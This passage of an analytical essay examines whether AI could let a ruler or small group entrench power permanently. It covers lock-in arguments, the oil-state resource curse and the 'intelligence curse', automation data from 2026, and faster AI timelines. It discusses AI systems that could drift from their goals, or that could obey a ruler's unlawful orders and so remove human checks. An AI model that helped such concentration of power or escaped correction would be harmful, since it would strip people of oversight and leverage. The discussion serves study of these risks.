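Succession is the most familiar objection. Finnveden and his colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that changes of leader were by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems don't age, so a dictator could leave power to one that shared his views. But they also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if ageing disappeared. Most evidently lose power for other reasons. An ageless ruler would therefore last only a little longer unless AI also protected the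 regime from those other dangers.

Rivalry is a stronger objection. Hitler's promised thousand-year Reich lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Rivals can also weaken a regime without war. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly assumes rivalry away, since the third part of its argument starts from an institution that already dominates the world. A regime that controlled only one country would have much less protection, however loyal its machines were.

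Errors could also build up in ways that copying doesn't prevent. The majority vote works only if copies fail independently, and a flaw in the original design would appear in all of them. AI systems must keep learning to be useful, and what they learn might change their goals. Finnveden and his colleagues admit that they can't rule out every source of this drift. They also assume that someone can first build AI that reliably pursues a chosen goal, which nobody yet knows how to do. They think a dominant institution would find this problem easier, because it could use slow, expensive methods without fearing faster competitors.

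A regime that was very afraid of drift could ban new philosophical ideas, or even stop technological progress. But a country that stopped inventing things would fall behind its rivals, so only a regime without rivals could use this remedy. The replies to the objections about error therefore also assume world dominance, which makes that assumption the weakest point of the argument.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said no in-depth technical report supported it, though he linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-wrote, provides much of the missing analysis of storage and error correction, but much less of how anyone would come to dominate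 the world.

For people alive today, a regime that lasted eighty years would be as irreversible as one that lasted a trillion. A regime could also become permanent in stages. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that a dominant group might at first secure its power for only a few decades, then use that time to secure it for centuries, with no clear moment when its values became locked in. Its opponents would have the best chance of removing it early on, when it might look no more permanent than the dictatorships they had already seen fall.

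## Does AI remove the need for other people's cooperation?

Finnveden and his colleagues imagine a permanent regime with no human soldiers who could mutiny. Most other fears about AI and power rest on a similar assumption, that rulers and firms have treated people fairly well because they needed them and that AI will end that need.

History only partly supports the idea that being needed protects people. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who got almost nothing in return because the law and armed patrols stopped them from leaving. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold what others need. Retired people, by contrast, do little paid work, but rich democracies still pay them pensions, partly because they vote and partly because most workers expect to retire.

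### What automation would have to replace

Workers can strike, quit or slow down, and sometimes a few of them can stop a whole operation. Suppose a ship can't leave port until ten crews have each done a different job, and machines take over every job except the crane mechanics'. The mechanics can still hold up every ship. They may even win better pay than before, because the port now saves nine crews' wages. Automation ends workers' leverage completely only when it reaches the last indispensable job. But the other nine crews lose their leverage long before that, and the mechanics may not be willing to strike for them.

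Taxpayers have leverage because governments need their money and can't force everyone to pay. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even basic state functions rely on widespread voluntary compliance. A tax office with 1,000 auditors might pursue 50,000 evaders a year, but it couldn't pursue five million. Automated auditors perhaps could, and then refusing in large numbers would no longer protect people. A government could also stop needing most people's money if AI companies paid enough tax. The taxpayers' leverage would then pass to the few people who own those companies.

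Soldiers can refuse to fire, and a government has to be careful about harming the part of the population its soldiers come from. A ruler could escape both constraints without automating the whole army. An autonomous force would only have to be strong enough to defeat the soldiers who refuse, and able to keep running until the fight is over. Human soldiers could therefore lose their veto while still doing 95% of the army's work.

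Officials who object to a harsh rule can leak it, delay it or interpret it generously. Automation removes this check only if it covers every decision and action needed to enforce the rule. An eviction, for example, might need a clerk to file the papers, a judge to rule and a bailiff to change the locks. If software replaces the clerk and the judge, the bailiff can still refuse, but the landlord only has to find one who is willing.

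The share of work that AI does therefore doesn't reliably show how much leverage people have left. The crane mechanics still have leverage when machines do 90% of the jobs, but the soldiers may lose theirs when machines do only 5%.

### Does oil wealth make governments less democratic?

States funded largely by oil are the closest existing test of what happens when governments need their people less. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their revenue comes from rents, such as payments from foreign oil buyers, rather than from taxing their citizens.

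In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, both inside and outside the Middle East. He tested three explanations and found at least some support for each. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less say in government. They can also spend more on internal security. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the social changes, such as wider education, that tend to favour democracy.

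The tax explanation comes closest to the worry about AI, but not all specialists accept it. Ross quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who held that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but saw little evidence that taxation there had ever led people to demand democracy.

Ross measured dependence by dividing a country's fuel exports by its GDP. He later discussed a flaw in this measure. Poor countries can't afford to burn much of their own oil, so they export more of it and look more dependent. Since poor countries are also less likely to be democracies, poverty could explain some of the link between dependence and a lack of democracy.

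Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the finding itself. They used data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past, which controls for lasting differences between countries, such as culture or geography. They found no sign that oil and other resources had held back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they classed 45 as helped or unaffected and eight as possibly harmed.

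In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the long record covers a time when there were hardly any oil states. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Then governments across the developing world took over their oil industries. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, non-producers became democratic more than twice as often as producers, and five times as often when only countries with at least $500 of oil per person were counted as producers.

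Andersen and Ross also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo had judged the 53 countries. Haber and Menaldo had treated a country becoming more democratic as evidence that oil did no harm, without checking how much countries without oil had improved. Many of the 53 had become more democratic, but countries without oil had improved much more.

The timing supports the argument about leverage. Oil did little harm to democracy while foreign firms took the profits, and the harm appeared when rulers gained their own income from it.

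By 2015 there were hundreds of studies of the resource curse. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) cites an analysis that pooled 246 estimates from 29 of them and found a consistent negative effect of oil on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Ross also describes a rare field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which the group exposed to taxation monitored public officials more and the group exposed to a windfall did not. The experiment is direct evidence that paying tax can make people monitor officials more, but it covered only villagers in one district.

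Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the curse is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small ones are in the data only because they survived as separate states. After correcting for this, they find no curse. Latin America's oil producers and Indonesia became democratic, and oil money may have helped new democracies last in some places.

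Even a ruler with plenty of oil money can need allies. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who explained Iran's 1979 revolution by arguing that the Shah's reliance on oil had left him without the support of any independent social class. Oil money let him ignore people, so few had a reason to defend him.

The evidence is much weaker for existing democracies. Some of the studies Ross reviews found that oil made them more stable, some found no effect, and others found harm only where institutions were weak. Guyana recently became a major oil producer, and Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, see no fundamental change there of the kind the theory predicts. Oil probably helps dictators stay in power, but there is much less evidence that an independent income turns a healthy democracy into a dictatorship.

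### Why Norway matters

Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. In its *Revised national budget 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Energy expected the state to take in about 686 billion kroner from oil and gas in 2026. Oil companies there pay a marginal tax rate of 78%, and the state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The government's revenues* (2025). The money goes into a national fund, from which the government can finance public services without using up the capital.

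The usual explanation is timing. Norway was a full democracy long before it found oil, as VoxEU's *Norway's wealth* points out, and it already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Larger studies are consistent with this. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and initially found signs of a resource curse, before they accounted for institutions that already supported democracy. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* found that oil's effect on democracy differs from country to country.

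But Norway has never stopped needing its people. Non-oil taxes came to just over 40% of mainland GDP (the economy without oil and gas) in 2025, according to Statistics Norway's *High and declining surplus*. Government spending was 61%, so these taxes could cover about two-thirds of it. If Norwegians stopped working, the government would be in serious trouble within months.

Norway shows that strong institutions can keep a windfall in public hands, but not whether those institutions would survive if the state did not need its citizens' work. *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a historical study of Norway's resource policy since 1900, draws only cautious conclusions even about the past, because the country still relies on oil and gas.

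### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the lesson of the oil states to AI. They argue that states and large companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their position by voting or rebelling. Silicon Valley firms, for example, have done their engineers' laundry because the engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor. If AI can do all the work, being able to leave no longer gives engineers leverage, and governments no longer get a return on schools, roads and healthy workers.

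Drago and Laine argue that even jobs that need a human touch will last only if somebody pays for them. Most parents would prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from educated citizens has no economic reason to fund schools, and parents without jobs can't pay the fees.

They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Saudi Arabia is diversifying its economy because demand for oil may fall, whereas AI won't run out. Oil states also need human engineers, soldiers and officials, but AI could eventually replace all of them.

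The comparison is good in one respect. In both cases a few actors control an expensive source of income that doesn't depend on most people's work. It is weaker in others:

- An oil field keeps most of its value when a neighbour finds oil too, but an AI model can lose its value within months when a competitor releases a better or cheaper one. Its owner has to keep spending to stay ahead, and competition may pass much of the gain on to customers. The owners of chips, land and power stations may therefore resemble oil sheikhs more than AI developers do.
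- Oil companies have to drill where the oil is, which helps Norway charge them 78%. An AI company can threaten to build its next data centre in a country with lower taxes. Most countries also have no leading AI company to tax.
- Oil states sell to foreigners who earn their money in other ways. If every country automated, it is less obvious who the customers would be. Drago and Laine's answer is that companies, governments and the very rich would buy from one another, perhaps to expand their territory or settle Mars.

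Rulers who depend equally little on their people's cooperation can still treat them very differently. Drago and Laine cite work by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had natural resource income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s, when both countries were desperately poor. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt. If they are right, people with little economic leverage can still influence their rulers through the threat of revolt.

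Drago and Laine doubt that a revolt would succeed against a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect it early and defeat it with drones. Their doubts are reasonable, but they concede that needing people's work isn't a ruler's only reason to look after them. If the threat of revolt can also give him a reason, he would have to automate his security forces as well as his economy before he could safely neglect everyone.

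*The Intelligence Curse* suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. The paper says the curse is taking hold when AI companies provide a share of revenue similar to oil's in Norway (about 30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%), or mining's in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third). But Norway and the Congo have almost the same share, and life in the two countries is very different. The measure shows that a government could fund itself while neglecting its people, but not whether it does neglect them. One reader of the paper objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions made the difference.

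*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar outcome, in which AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### How much AI had taken over by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

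That is very fast progress, but people are still needed for most projects. If a client needs five such projects to succeed, and each has an independent 41.3% chance, all five will succeed only about 1% of the time (0.413⁵). The index also covers only work that people can do remotely on a computer, so it is little evidence of whether AI could replace soldiers or bailiffs.

Software has changed the most. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Using ratings from its own models, it also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Other companies are probably well behind, because Anthropic sells Claude and knows best how to use it.

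Call centres are a better guide to ordinary jobs. Chatbots seem well suited to the work, but employers still need most of the workers. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in October 2026 that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, though the Philippine industry says it added about 60,000 workers in 2025. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

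Labour's share of national income is the broadest measure, but it would probably change late. Suppose programmers earn 2% of GDP and AI halves their pay. Labour's share, which has long been about 60% in America, would fall by one point, which could easily look like an ordinary fluctuation. The share can also fall without anyone earning less. If the economy grows by 20% while total wages stay the same, it drops from 60% to 50%.

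All these figures describe tasks, and a company can automate tasks while people still make the decisions. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, but somebody at the company still decides what to build and whether to release it.

This is reassuring if the worry is that machines will take control, but much less so if the worry is that a few people will. Suppose a manager makes every decision herself while AI does all the work that 500 engineers used to do. Humans are fully in charge, but no engineer can stop her by resigning. In a hospital where software chooses every treatment and doctors carry it out, the doctors have lost the decisions but could still shut the hospital by going on strike. Rules that keep a human in charge protect against the loss of control in the hospital, but they don't limit the manager's power.

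### If the change takes a few years

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts for advanced AI much earlier. All the forecasters in the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected such AI soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and forecasts that have changed this much could change again. The forecasts also cover only what AI will be able to do, and armies and tax offices may take much longer to rely on it.

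If the forecasts are right and adoption is fast, gradual disempowerment would be gradual only in that nobody seized power on a particular day. Kulveit's group would lose part of its case, because people would almost certainly notice if most office jobs vanished within four years. But its argument about weakened responses would become stronger, because a response that took five years would come too late.

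Short timelines strengthen Davidson's case for working on coups first, because the AI that would make coups possible could arrive within a year or two. They also cast doubt on his reassurance that a slow process gives people years to study it. He could reply that capable AI advisers would arrive just as early, though people would still need time to act on the advice.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the Cuban missile crisis to show how haste affects decisions. If the 20th century had happened ten times as fast, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he and his colleagues would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

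On a faster schedule, the danger Hadshar describes would mostly just arrive sooner. Her Apex story begins in 2029 with AI that can do AI research, a capability the AI Futures Project now expects about two years earlier. Duvenaud also expects a mix of slow and fast change. He told 80,000 Hours that people will most likely lose influence gradually until much of the military is automated, and that something fast, such as a coup, will then follow. On a short schedule, the coup might come while most people still had jobs and votes that mattered, and the slow process would never finish.

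Rapid change also strengthens Jedlička's argument for pushback in one way and weakens it in another. Sudden mass layoffs would cause more alarm than a slow decline in hiring, but unions, parties and new laws usually take years to build. If change came very fast, angry crowds might therefore form before anyone was able to negotiate for them.

If AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, most workers, soldiers and officials would still be needed well into the 2040s. They could use that leverage to win lasting protection, but the change would also be harder to notice than in a faster transition, because people would come to see each new stage as normal. If AI spreads within a few years, the change would be obvious, and the main problem would be that nobody could respond fast enough.

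### What leverage people could keep

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, and people who lose their work to AI could soon be a majority. Pensioners already win a large share of public money without working for it. But Duvenaud worries that if everyone lived solely on a basic income from the state, the only way to get richer would be to campaign for a bigger payment to one's own group. He thinks politics would become so unstable that governments would want to take decision-making power away from their citizens.

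People also have to carry out the result of a vote. A president who loses an election usually leaves office partly because officials and soldiers would stop obeying him if he stayed. Courts rely on the same people to enforce their rulings. If AI systems do the work of those officials and soldiers, elections and laws protect people only when the systems obey the winner and the courts. Votes and laws can therefore replace people's economic leverage only while some of the people or AI systems carrying out orders are willing to refuse unlawful ones.

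Ownership could be another protection. Norway's fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen, by Drago and Laine's figures, and Norwegians don't have to work in the oil industry to benefit from it. A government could build up a similar stake in AI companies, chips or power stations while it still depended on its voters, since it might have less reason to share the proceeds later. Such a fund would help citizens of the United States or China much more than those of countries with nothing comparable to buy, unless those countries invested abroad, as Norway does. It would also make people depend on the state that manages it.

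People could also have their own AI systems. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, because such systems could warn people of dangers and help them to organise. But he doubts that governments would tolerate AI that was very good at helping people organise against them. He expects officials to have systems that do whatever they ask, while everyone else gets "hobbled civilian versions". Open-weight models make such limits harder to enforce. Even excellent AI advice, though, can't restore the power of strikes against an employer who doesn't need workers.

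Societies could also deliberately keep some need for cooperation. An army could build its AI systems to refuse orders to fire on peaceful protesters, as some soldiers would. The general might order his technicians to remove the restriction, but if any change to the system required the separate approval of parliament, a court and the manufacturer, he would need the agreement of people outside his command. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up, which here means while the general still needs human soldiers.
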